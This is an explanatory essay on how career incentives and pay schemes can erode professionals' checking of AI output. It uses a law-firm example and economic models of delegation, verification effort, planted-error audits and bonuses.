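# Labour Market Pressure and the Checking of AI Output

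## The claim and what would make it true

Lawyers, programmers, doctors and accountants increasingly hand parts of their work to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems make mistakes that can look like competent work, and the usual safeguard is a professional who checks the output before anyone relies on it. That professional also competes with others for jobs, promotion and clients. If the competition rewards the people who check least, the safeguard will weaken even if nobody intends it to.

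Suppose two lawyers at the same firm, Adams and Burke, draft briefs with the same AI tool, which sometimes invents a case or misquotes a real one. Adams opens every case the draft cites and reads the relevant passage before she signs. Burke skims the draft for style and files it. By the end of the year, he has filed 50% more briefs than she has, and both are being considered for partner. If a judge catches Burke citing a case that does not exist, the firm may well choose Adams, since courts have sanctioned lawyers for that. If nobody catches him, the partners see that both lawyers have clean records and that Burke has done more work.

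### Checking, oversight and automation bias

Verification, or checking, means examining AI output for errors before relying on it, for example by opening a cited case or running tests on generated code. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a mathematical model of workers who use AI, separates two quantities that the everyday word "carefulness" combines. Verification effort is the time and attention a person spends checking a piece of output. Verification reliability is how likely the person is to find an error for a given amount of effort. For example, a tax specialist may take two minutes to spot a misread statute that a generalist would miss in an hour. Adams practises checked delegation, which means handing a task to AI and checking the result before using it. Burke practises unchecked delegation, which means using the result without checking it.

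Some errors are hard for even a diligent checker to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York court system's rules on AI, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A fabricated citation is an error of commission, which a lawyer can catch by looking it up. A missing precedent is an error of omission, and finding it means doing the research again because nothing in the text shows that it is missing. Adams's habit protects her clients from fabricated citations but does little to catch missing precedents.

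Human oversight is the wider arrangement that lets a person notice, correct or stop what an AI system does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three versions of it. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall performance. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require oversight of certain systems. Adams and Burke are both in the loop, and a rule that a human must approve each filing would treat them alike. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several reasons such a person can fail to protect anyone: they see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check, or have no authority to stop the work. A career incentive would add another, because a person may have the means and the authority but hurt their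 career by using them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, known from aviation and monitoring work. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its bad advice. One reason, which Lisanne Bainbridge gave in 1983 and *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) restates, is that automation leaves humans with monitoring, the role they perform worst.

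Burke may have no such bias. He may know that the tool invents cases and skip the check because he would rather use the hour for another brief. Training that corrects an inflated opinion of the tool would help a biased lawyer, but it would not change Burke's behaviour if this is his reason.

### Why checking is hard to see from outside

When Adams checks a draft that contains no errors, she files the same document Burke would have filed without checking. The difference in their work shows only over many briefs. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool puts a serious error into one brief in twenty. Burke then has a 95% chance of filing a clean brief next time, and about a 60% chance of filing ten in a row. A partner who compares the last ten briefs from each lawyer will often be unable to tell whose work is better.

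The economists Fahn and Li point out that a document's length, polish and coherence were rough signals of effort when a person had to produce them, but AI now supplies all three with little effort. Checking still takes time and effort and is, in their words, "largely invisible", while employers judge people on what they deliver.

Formal records do not show how well people check AI output. Where a New York judge has adopted the court system's model rule on AI, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies having reviewed it, but as Williams notes, the signature cannot establish that the review was effective. Statistics on how often reviewers accept AI drafts unchanged are also ambiguous, because a high rate may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

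The partner could open the cited cases himself, but the firm would then pay for Adams's checking twice. In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, Cao (2026) states that an evaluator would inspect work when his ability to tell two kinds of work apart, multiplied by the difference in their value, exceeds the cost of inspecting. Cao is comparing work that rests on long human learning with generated work that resembles it, but a partner wondering which associate checks can make the same calculation. If he would reach the right verdict half the time, the difference is worth $400 and inspection costs $300, he expects to gain only $200 from inspecting, so he does not inspect. Adams and Burke then earn the same credit per brief, so Burke earns more in total because he produces more briefs.

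### Selection, adaptation and overload

Three separate processes could lead the firm to check a smaller share of its AI output in five years than it does now, so a drop alone would not show that competition had favoured the careless.

Selection is a change in who holds the jobs that happens because employers hire, keep or promote some kinds of worker more than others. Adams leaves or stalls, while Burke becomes a partner and recruits people who work as he does, though neither of them changes. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, explain the logic with giraffes. Necks lengthened over generations because longer-necked animals got more food and left more offspring, and no individual giraffe had to stretch its neck. The paper applies this logic to research laboratories, where methods that yield more publications can spread because the people who use them win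 posts and train students, even if every researcher is honest. Burke, likewise, might sincerely believe that a skim is enough, and his way of working can still spread as long as that belief helps his career.

Adaptation is a change in how the same people work, in response to rewards, workload or habit. For example, Adams keeps her job but starts opening only every third case. She may have a decent reason. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) observes that checks on a more reliable AI catch fewer errors, so each check is less worthwhile in the short term if it takes the same time and effort and an error would do the same harm. She may also lose the ability to check cases without choosing to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears down the mental capacities that oversight needs.

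Overload means that there is more output than anyone can read. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, expresses it as a capacity limit:

checked share = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*κG*), up to a maximum of 1

Here *m* is the share of checking that machines can do, *V* is the human capacity available, *κ* is the capacity that one item uses, and *G* is the number of items. In Gan's example, machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have capacity for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output doubles while the same reviewers work just as hard as before, the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

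| Process | What personnel and work records would contain | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Each person's checking stays steady, but careful people leave or stall and careless people rise | Change what employers look at when they hire and promote; trace errors to people |
| Adaptation | The same people check less than they used to | Change rewards, training and tools for current staff |
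| Overload | Hours spent checking hold steady while unread output piles up | Limit the volume, add reviewers or automate part of the checking |

A remedy can be useless if it addresses the wrong process. Promoting Adams will not give her more time in the day, and a training course will not keep her at a firm that promotes people based on the volume of their work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes addressing overload by capping how much work is admitted to review in each period, and warns that more accurate AI may not help if it also increases the volume.

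These processes can reinforce one another. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models review as a queue, in which every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it. When the queue grows, a sensible reviewer examines only the riskier drafts and spends less time even on those. Overload then leads to adaptation, and the reviewer may keep checking less after the queue has cleared.

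Researchers can separate selection from adaptation by using data that track individuals over time. An example that doesn't involve AI is the American company Safelite, which in 1994 and 1995 moved its windscreen installers from hourly wages to pay per window. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker was 36% higher under the new scheme. When he compared each installer's output before and after the change, the gain was 20%, which is the part due to adaptation. Some of the rest came from a change in the workforce, as productive installers became less likely to leave and the firm could hire better ones. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60%, but individual installers took about as much as before, so nearly all of the fall came from turnover. Company averages could not have shown that the new scheme raised output mostly through adaptation but reduced sick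 leave almost entirely through selection.

*From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the same separation into a simulated firm whose employees are AI models. In the adaptation stage, the employees keep their jobs and revise written notes on how to work. In the selection stage, the firm ranks the employees each period, keeps the top-ranked ones and replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of them.

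### Four conditions for selection

Smaldino and McElreath start from Darwin's requirements for natural selection: individuals vary, the variation affects survival or reproduction, and offspring inherit it. A labour market can do without literal inheritance. Burke is still Burke next year, so a lasting habit is enough, and the juniors he trains may pick it up as well. Applied to checking, the logic yields four conditions:

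1. Workers differ lastingly in how much they check.
2. Checking less raises the output that employers or clients reward.
3. Courts, clients and employers trace too few errors to cancel that gain.
4. Rewards decide who stays and who rises.

All four conditions have to hold at once. Competition also need not favour low effort. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) responded to the pessimistic account of research with a model in which labs can spend effort on choosing better hypotheses. They identified circumstances in which pressure to publish is compatible with good work.

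The claim requires lasting differences in how reliably people check AI output. The best test is for an employer or researcher to plant known errors in the output and see whether checkers find them. The condition would hold if the same people ranked in much the same order when tested again months later, on other tasks or in another job. A wide spread of scores on one afternoon would not be enough, because tiredness, workload and luck also produce a spread. Catching few planted errors can mean low effort or low reliability, so a good test would also record what people opened and for how long.

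**Rewarded output.** Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the need to check by hand often leaves lawyers with a negligible net benefit from AI. If that is right, a lawyer who skips the check keeps nearly all the time AI saves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to expect this advantage to grow, since the cost of automating a task is falling much faster than the human cost of checking the result. But saved time helps a career only if it raises something the employer rewards. A firm that bills by the hour may earn more from Adams's checking than from Burke's speed, while a fixed fee per brief favours Burke. The evidence would have to compare people of similar skill on the measure that decides their pay or promotion. Otherwise, able people who both check more and produce more will hide the effect.

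**Weak tracing.** A traced error is one that somebody finds and attributes to the person who let it through. At the invented rate of one serious error in twenty unchecked briefs, if somebody traces one such error in ten, a lawyer like Burke who files fifteen unchecked briefs a month has a traced error about once every thirteen months. By then he is about 65 briefs ahead of Adams, who files ten a month. A private reprimand might not outweigh that lead, but losing his licence certainly would. Three things therefore matter: how often unchecked work is wrong, how often someone traces the error, and how severe the consequences are for the person responsible. Nobody can calculate the tracing rate from a list of punished lawyers, because the list omits the errors that nobody noticed. An audit of randomly chosen filings could provide an estimate of those errors.

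According to Lazear, Safelite could easily trace faulty work because a badly fitted windscreen usually broke soon and the company knew who had installed it. The installer replaced it in his own time and paid for the glass. Under another arrangement, his colleagues had to do the repair unpaid, and they pressed repeat offenders to improve or resign. This pressure favours care through adaptation when an installer improves and through selection when he resigns.

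**Rewards must decide careers.** A bonus for speed makes Burke richer, but if Adams keeps her job and her prospects, the mix of people stays the same. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) states that in research the process needs bottlenecks in hiring and promotion, where success is correlated with numbers people can exploit. For the checking of AI output, the evidence would be personnel records of who was hired, promoted or dismissed, compared with both their output and their checking.

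Selection can act on firms as well as people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the broadest version of the claim, that companies that maintain strict human oversight lose ground to rivals that cede more control to AI. The relevant records for this version are market shares and closures. A firm could lose ground this way even if it promoted its most careful staff.

The most direct test of the claim about people would be for a large firm to plant errors in the AI drafts of several hundred new associates, record who caught them, and look up ten years later who had made partner. That would be slow and expensive, and nobody appears to have done it, so the available evidence tests the claim's conditions only separately. For instance, an experiment in which many doctors missed a planted error would show that they checked poorly on that task, but not whether the doctors who missed it went on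 to run the department.

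## When a worker gains by not checking

Burke could know exactly how often the AI tool errs and still be best off filing its drafts unchecked. Huang and colleagues use a model of one worker, one task and one AI system to show how this can happen. The worker chooses what is best for her, while the institution that employs her has more at stake in a correct result and bears less of the burden of her effort.

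### The parts of the model

The worker chooses how likely she is to hand the task to AI and how much effort to spend checking its output. The table lists the symbols with the illustrative values that Huang and colleagues use. They chose these values to make the effects easy to see and did not estimate them from a real workplace. The efficiency of 0.6 is one value in the range they consider.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
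|---|---|---|
| *d* | Probability that the worker delegates the task to AI | Her choice, from 0 to 1 |
| *s* | Verification effort | Her choice, from 0 to 1 |
| *α* | Verification reliability | Differs between workers |
| *β* | Execution efficiency, or how cheaply she does the task by hand | 0.6 |
| *C* | Cost to her of doing the task by hand, equal to 5 × (1 − *β*) | 2 |
| *w* | Chance that she gets the task right by hand | 0.75 |
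| *a* | Chance that the AI gets it right | 0.65 |
| *b* and *ℓ* | Benefit from a correct result and loss from a wrong one | 8 and 6 for the worker, 14 and 12 for the institution |
| *ξ* | Share of the worker's cost that counts for the institution | 0.3 |

The detection function *φ*(*s*) gives the chance that checking catches an error when there is one. It has diminishing returns, because early effort finds the obvious errors and later effort finds fewer. The example uses

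*φ*(*s*) = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2*αs*)

A worker with a reliability of 1 catches half of the AI's errors at half effort and two-thirds at full effort. A worker with a reliability of 0.1 catches only a sixth at full effort.

A worker who finds an error discards the AI's output and does the task herself. A correct result can therefore come from her own manual work, from the AI, or from her second attempt after she has caught the AI's error. The chance of success adds up these routes:

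*p*(*d*, *s*) = (1 − *d*) × *w* + *d* × *a* + *d* × (1 − *a*) × *φ*(*s*) × *w*

Her cost has matching parts. She pays *C* if she works by hand. If she delegates, she pays for the checking, which costs *s* in the example, and pays *C* as well whenever she finds an error. The AI's own running cost is zero here:

cost(*d*, *s*) = (1 − *d*) × *C* + *d* × [*s* + (1 − *a*) × *φ*(*s*) × *C*]

The worker's utility is *b* × *p* − *ℓ* × (1 − *p*) − cost. The institution's utility has the same form, but its *b* and *ℓ* are larger and it subtracts only *ξ* × cost. A right result rather than a wrong one is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, while an hour of her effort counts less than a third as much for the institution as for her. She chooses *d* and *s* to maximise her own utility, and the institution's utility depends on those choices.

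### Adams and Burke in numbers

Suppose Adams and Burke both have an execution efficiency of 0.6, but her verification reliability is 1 and his is 0.1. The formulas give these results:

| Way of working | Chance of a correct result | Cost to the worker | Utility for the worker | Utility for the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 0.75 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Unchecked delegation | 0.65 | 0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
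| Checked delegation by Adams (*s* ≈ 0.72) | 0.80 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 8.6 |

Burke does best by delegating without checking. Compared with manual work, his accuracy falls by ten percentage points, so he loses 1.4 (a tenth of 14), but he saves 2 in effort, for a net gain of 0.6. The firm loses 2.6 from the same drop in accuracy and counts only 0.6 of the saving, so it ends up 2 worse off than if it had never bought the tool.

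Burke could check the AI's output, but he would be worse off if he did. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and catching an error is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2 = 8.5 to him, so checking with effort *s* gives him a net gain of 0.35 × 8.5 × *φ*(*s*) − *s*. The first small amount of effort catches errors at a rate of 2*α* per unit, so each unit brings him 5.95*α* − 1. He gains only if *α* exceeds about 0.17, while the firm gains from the same effort once *α* exceeds about 0.02. Workers whose *α* is between those two figures, including Burke, skip checks that the firm would want them to make.

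Adams does better by checking than Burke does by not checking, 4.1 against 3.1, even though nobody rewards her for the effort. So the model does not imply that careful people lose out in general. Unchecked delegation is tempting for workers who are bad at catching errors, because checking would take effort and gain them little. Someone with a reliability of 0.25 would check a little, and would look diligent to anyone who asked whether she had checked, but the firm would still be worse off than with manual work, since it breaks even only at a reliability of about 0.38.

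Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes a similar calculation in minutes. In his model, checking stops paying when the AI's error rate falls below

*κ* / (*c* − *R*)

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *c* is the time that a missed error costs later, and *R* is the time it takes to fix one that the checker has found. If these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%. Lijo's worker counts all 600 minutes, although he notes that the person who pays them is often someone else. If she counted only 60 of them, the threshold would rise to 10%, and she would stop checking an AI that got one draft in eleven wrong.

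Some evidence supports the assumption that people weigh checking this way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment in which participants engaged more with AI output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable.

### Why behaviour changes suddenly

In the basic model, a worker who gradually becomes slower at manual work switches all at once from delegating nothing to delegating everything. For a given level of checking, the success rate and the cost are both averages of the manual and delegated outcomes, weighted by *d*, so each additional point of delegation changes her utility by the same amount. She should delegate everything if that amount is positive and nothing if it is negative.

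A poor checker like Burke switches from manual work to unchecked AI output at an efficiency of 0.72, where the burden of manual work exactly equals the 1.4 he would lose in accuracy. At 0.73 he does the task by hand and the firm gets about 7.1. At 0.71 he hands it to the AI unchecked and the firm gets 4.9. Because the change is abrupt, a manager who planned to step in when his care slipped a little would have no warning.

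The move from unchecked to checked delegation is smoother. In the example, effort rises from zero, though quickly, as reliability passes 0.17. The move from manual work to checked delegation is another jump, and it can hurt the institution. For a worker whose efficiency is 0.8, manual work costs only 1. She works by hand while her reliability is below about 0.35, and the institution gets 7.2. Just above that level, she delegates everything and checks with an effort of about 0.75, and the institution gets 7.0. Her improvement as a checker therefore leaves the institution slightly worse off until her reliability reaches about 0.39.

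Huang and colleagues extend the simple set-up by adding a small penalty for relying on AI heavily, equal to 0.1*d². A worker who stands to gain less than 0.2 from delegation then delegates only part of her work, but Burke, who gains 0.6, still delegates everything. The researchers also let tasks vary in difficulty. A worker may then do some tasks by hand and delegate others, which smooths the average, but some workers still become less valuable to the institution than they were without AI.

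### Better AI, tight deadlines and misplaced trust

A more accurate AI gives people more reason to delegate, and the institution may lose when they do. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.70, and consider a poor checker with an efficiency of 0.8. Working by hand gives her a utility of 3.5. Delegating without checking would have given her 3.1 with the old AI but gives her 3.8 with the new one, so she switches, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 6.2. The upgrade raises the efficiency below which poor checkers delegate from 0.72 to 0.86. Burke was already delegating, so the upgrade raises his firm's utility from 4.9 to 6.2, still below the 6.9 it would get if he worked by hand. The upgrade also makes checking less worthwhile, and at Burke's efficiency the reliability needed to justify it rises from 0.17 to about 0.20.

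This harm depends on the AI being less accurate than the worker. If the AI were right 90% of the time, unchecked delegation would give the firm 11.4, far more than manual work. The worker and the firm would still disagree about checking, since a worker with an efficiency of 0.6 would check only if her reliability exceeded 0.59, while the firm would gain from some checking at any reliability above 0.08. But the disagreement would matter less, because at a reliability of 0.5, full checking would add only about 0.6 to the firm's 11.4. For tasks at which AI is already more accurate than the people who use it, the model therefore gives reason to worry about uncaught errors, but not to return to manual work.

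Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, had reached a similar result with a simpler model. His worker can make an effort to be certain of the right answer, or follow the machine without effort. If the effort takes away a tenth of what a right answer is worth to her, she makes it only when the machine leaves her between 10% and 90% sure that a given answer is right. A more precise machine leaves her in that range less often, so she makes less effort and some of its high-confidence mistakes get through. Accuracy is perfect with a flawless machine or a useless one, because with a useless one she always does the work, but it is lower in between.

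He then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. He gave them AI recommendations of varying quality and told them which quality they were getting. The applications came from survey data that included the candidates' measured mathematical ability, so he knew which choices were right. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and chose less accurately than those with the worse AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

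People can put less effort into a task when an AI helps and still get better results. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment that paid online participants to judge whether statements were true, with or without an AI's estimate. The estimate reduced their effort by about a tenth, whereas the paper puts the reduction in Dell'Acqua's study at nearly 40%. Their accuracy still rose from 69% to 72%, because the information in the estimate raised accuracy more than the reduced effort lowered it. In both experiments, people did less work when the AI seemed to have done it, but whether the final result gets worse depends on how much less they do and what the AI contributes.

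A shortage of time can have the same effect as an upgrade. Huang and colleagues give the worker a budget of 0.6 to cover manual work and checking. The poor checker, with an efficiency of 0.8, needs 1 unit to do the task by hand. She can no longer do all her work that way, so she hands work to the AI unchecked, although she would rather not. Adams would like to spend 0.72 on checking but has to stop at 0.6. A firm that sets deadlines on the assumption that everyone uses AI may unintentionally impose such a budget.

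Overestimating the AI also leads to more unchecked delegation. Suppose the poor checker with an efficiency of 0.8 believes that the AI is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%. She expects 3.8 from delegating but gets 3.1, when she would have got 3.5 by doing the work by hand. The institution gets 4.9 instead of 7.2. Unlike in Burke's case, better information would help both the worker and the institution. Underestimating the AI can protect the institution by accident. If Burke thought the AI was right only 60% of the time, he would do the work by hand. But underestimating the AI can also keep a worker from using it where it would help.

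In Lijo's version, a worker who believes that the AI errs ten times less often than it does can save about 12 minutes of recorded time per task but lose everyone combined 33.5 minutes, once the effects of missed errors are counted. Someone who timed her work would conclude that trusting the AI had saved time. Lijo tested the direction of this effect on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. He gave a Claude model 40 drafts of a financial brief, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, and told it the penalty for each lookup and each missed error. It caught every wrong figure when he told it the true error rate. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of all the drafts.

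### One clinician's X-rays

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real records. They use one clinician's readings from an experiment in which doctors read chest X-rays with and without AI help, at least two weeks apart. A reading counts as correct only if it matches the experts on all 14 conditions. They kept cases that had taken the clinician between half and twice the average time and dropped the few in which the clinician seemed to have overruled a correct AI reading, which left 38 cases.

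The clinician alone was right in 17 of the 38 cases (0.447), the AI alone in 14 (0.368), and the clinician with the AI in 15 (0.395). The paper's cost per case, which it bases on time, falls from 172.5 without AI to 116.8 with it. Taken at face value, this is the same trade as in the worked example, with less effort and lower accuracy.

However, the clinician's recorded time was longer with AI than without it. Huang and colleagues got the lower figure of 116.8 by subtracting an estimate of the time spent reading the AI's output and entering answers. If entering answers is part of the job, the AI saved this clinician no time.

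The accuracy figures are also fragile. The authors calculate from the difference between 14 and 15 correct cases that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, which implies a verification reliability of 0.11. One different reading would have changed that estimate greatly. The AI may also be well behind current systems. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, which studied what appear to be the same 324 Stanford cases, used predictions from a model called CheXpert.

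According to the fitted model, this clinician would do best to work without AI. The records cannot confirm that, because the experimental design determined when the clinician saw the AI's predictions. The records also cannot show that the clinician weighed costs and benefits as the model assumes, because the authors used that assumption to estimate how much a correct reading was worth to the clinician. They describe the exercise as a way to map data to parameters, not as a test of the model's causal claims.

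### What the model leaves out

The model describes one worker who does one task once. In their slides for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Huang and colleagues say they have yet to add learning, loss of skills and teamwork, among other things. Each could change the results. Burke might get better at checking with practice, or Adams might lose her ability to draft a brief by hand, which would make her second attempts less reliable.

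The model also leaves out rivals and promotion. Burke's only reward for skipping the check is the effort he saves. In the law firm he used that time to file more briefs, and if the partners reward volume, his gain is larger than 0.6. If a traced error would end his career, his loss from a wrong result is much larger than 6. The model therefore gives a reason some people would choose not to check, but it cannot show whether they get ahead of those who do.

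Finally, the worker's stakes are fixed here, although an employer has some control over them. A right result is worth 14 more to Burke than a wrong one. If the difference were more than 20, he would go back to doing the task by hand. The firm loses 2 each time he delegates the task without checking the result, so it has a reason to raise his stakes, for instance by paying him more for correct results.

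## Why paying for correct results stops producing checks

Raising Burke's stakes works in that example because his AI is wrong 35% of the time. If it were wrong once in a hundred drafts, he could collect 99% of any reward for correct results without checking, and checking could earn him at most the last 1%. A firm therefore has to pay more to get somebody to check the AI as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper of the same title. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), Yin, Su and Li proved a more general version and proposed a way round it.

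### The price of a check

Yin and colleagues consider a worker who receives AI output that is wrong with probability *p*. She chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs her *c*(*e*). If the output contains an error, she finds and corrects it with probability *q*(*e*). Her employer cannot see her effort. The final result is correct with probability

1 − *p* × (1 − *q*(*e*))

In the simplest case, *q*(*e*) = *e*, the cost of effort is *e*²/2 and the employer pays a reward *R* for each correct result. Her expected payoff is then

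*R* × (1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2

An extra unit of effort raises her expected pay by *Rp* and costs her *e*. She stops where the two are equal, so *e* = *Rp*. To hold her effort at 0.5, the employer needs a reward of 0.5/*p*:

| AI error rate | Reward for a correct result | Expected pay per task | Expected pay if she never checks | Errors she corrects per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 50 |
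| 1 in 100 | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 | 0.5 |

In every row, checking adds 0.25 to the worker's pay and takes effort equivalent to 0.125 in pay. She would get the rest of her pay even if she passed on the AI's output unchecked. In the second row, the employer pays about ten times as much as in the first for a tenth as many corrections, so each corrected error costs about a hundred times as much.

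The first theorem in the paper covers every scheme in which pay is a linear function of correct results. If the worker cares only about her average pay and the employer can never pay her less than zero, keeping her effort above any fixed level requires expected pay of at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is a constant that depends on that level. Spot checks do not reduce the expected pay, because an employer who inspects one task in ten, and pays only for correct results among those, needs a reward ten times as large.

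An employer might reasonably want less checking as errors become rarer, but this kind of pay discourages even checks that are well worth making. Suppose an error costs the employer 50 and the AI errs once in 100 tasks. If the employer could do the checking at the same cost as the worker, the best effort would be 0.5. But using *R* to induce any effort is worthwhile for the employer only if an error costs more than (1 − *p*)/*p*², which is 9,900. At an error rate of one in ten, the threshold is 90.

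That calculation assumes the employer would otherwise pay nothing. If the worker would not take the job for less than about 50 a task, the employer can pay the whole sum only for a correct result and get the checking done for almost no extra money. But 50 is a hundred times what a full check costs the worker, so this works only where checking is a very small part of the job.

### More elaborate schemes

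The second theorem allows any rule that bases pay on the record of correct and incorrect results, provided that a better record never reduces pay. This includes bonuses for passing an accuracy threshold, comparisons with other workers and "gold questions", which are test items with known answers that data-labelling companies often use. The worker may also dislike risk. Expected pay must still be at least

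*μ*⁻¹(*C* log(1/*p*))

where *μ* converts money into utility. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, this is simply *C* log(1/*p*). It still grows without limit as errors become rarer, but much more slowly than 1/*p*. Going from one error in 10 tasks to one in 100 doubles it.

The proof requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knew the rate could write a rule for that rate alone. When the AI errs once in 100 tasks, a bonus of about 82 for an error-free batch of 100 tasks would also make 0.5 the worker's best choice of effort. She would earn it about 61% of the time, so it would cost roughly 0.50 a task instead of 49.75. But the employer would have to find every error in the batch, and the batch would have to grow as the AI improved. At one error in 10,000 tasks, the worker would have to complete about 10,000 tasks before learning whether she had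 earned the bonus.

Firms may decide that the checks are not worth buying. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three responses that Bastani and Cachon consider rational: limiting or delaying the use of advanced AI, relying on it entirely and accepting some failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The last has some support, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters chose more accurately with the worse AI. Before a firm stops checking, it has to know that errors are rare enough, and finding out takes a lot of checking. With Lijo's illustrative costs, it would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below his threshold of 0.85%.

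Bastani and Cachon also favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. In the worked example, suppose the AI errs once in 100 tasks, but all its errors fall within a tenth of the tasks that the worker can recognise in advance. The error rate there is one in ten, so a reward of 5 on those tasks is enough. This costs an average of 0.475 per task instead of 49.75 and corrects just as many errors. People already seem to direct their effort roughly this way. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants in their fact-checking experiment tried less hard when the AI was confident. Whether that is sensible depends on how often confident predictions are right.

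Cachon's other suggestion, in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, is to make inspection quicker or easier. Halving the effort inspection takes would halve the reward needed, but if the AI's error rate halved again, the reward needed would return to its earlier level.

### Planted errors

Checking brings so little reward under these schemes because the AI is nearly always right. Yin and colleagues propose making it wrong on purpose. On each task, with probability *ρ*, the employer shows the worker an output that contains a known error, and pays her a bonus *b* if she corrects it. She does not know which tasks these are when she decides how hard to check. An extra unit of effort raises her expected bonus by *ρb*, so in the simple case

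*e* = *ρb*

The formula does not include the AI's own error rate, so her effort and expected bonus stay the same however accurate the AI becomes. With *ρ* = 0.05 and *b* = 10, her effort is 0.5 and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task. Ordinary gold questions don't sustain her effort in this way, because the AI usually gets them right and she passes without checking, whereas she always misses a planted error if she doesn't check.

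The planted tasks yield no new work, and the employer must pay for the bonuses and for creating the tasks. Planting errors in one task in 100 and paying a bonus of 50 would produce the same effort for the same expected bonus, with less wasted work. But a risk-averse worker would value the rarer, larger bonus less and so would check less.

The employer must know the right answer to each planted task. This can be fairly easy. For example, a law firm that alters one quotation in a sound brief knows where the error is, although it must also make sure that nobody files the altered version.

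Workers must also be unable to recognise the planted errors without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing genuine mistakes that people corrected in the past. Genuine mistakes are harder to recognise, but the employer needs a stock of them. If a worker has some idea which tasks contain planted errors, her effort on an ordinary-looking task depends on how likely she thinks it is to contain one. If she puts that probability at 0.04 instead of 0.05, her effort on the task falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can always tell which tasks contain planted errors, she has no reason to check the others.

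In tests by Yin and colleagues, the scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and about 70% on protein data. They simulated the workers and used the model's formula to set their effort, so the savings are not evidence of how real people would respond.

Motivation also has limits. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. As the AI improves and errors become rarer, the same effort may therefore catch a smaller share of them. Planted errors might help with this too, since they make errors less rare, but they also take some of the reviewers' time.

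### Paying for signs of effort

An employer who cannot see effort could reward a visible sign of it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tried this with 180 online participants, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus another 3p if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for classifying the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

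| | Pay for correct answers only | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose to do the work, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

The bonus on every image greatly reduced outright acceptance of the AI's answers, but accuracy fell slightly. Some participants who gave the AI's answer may have reached it independently, but others said they had avoided accepting it outright to collect the bonus. A manager who looked only at the rate of outright acceptance would have thought the scheme was a success. The targeted bonus did better, especially on images that people usually classified better than the AI, where accuracy rose from about 50% to 57%. Participants offered the targeted bonus completed an average of 23.6 images, compared with 25.4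 for those paid only for correct answers.

### Fines and what a worker can lose

Both of Yin and colleagues' impossibility theorems assume that pay cannot fall below zero, so they do not cover fines. Suppose the employer pays a fixed wage and charges the worker *F* for each error she lets through. Her effort is then *e* = *Fp*, the same formula as for the reward. If the AI errs once in 100 tasks, an effort of 0.5 requires a fine of 50, but she pays it only about once every 200 tasks. A wage of 0.375 a task would cover her expected fines and compensate her for her effort whatever the AI's error rate, so the employer's wage bill would no longer grow as errors become rarer.

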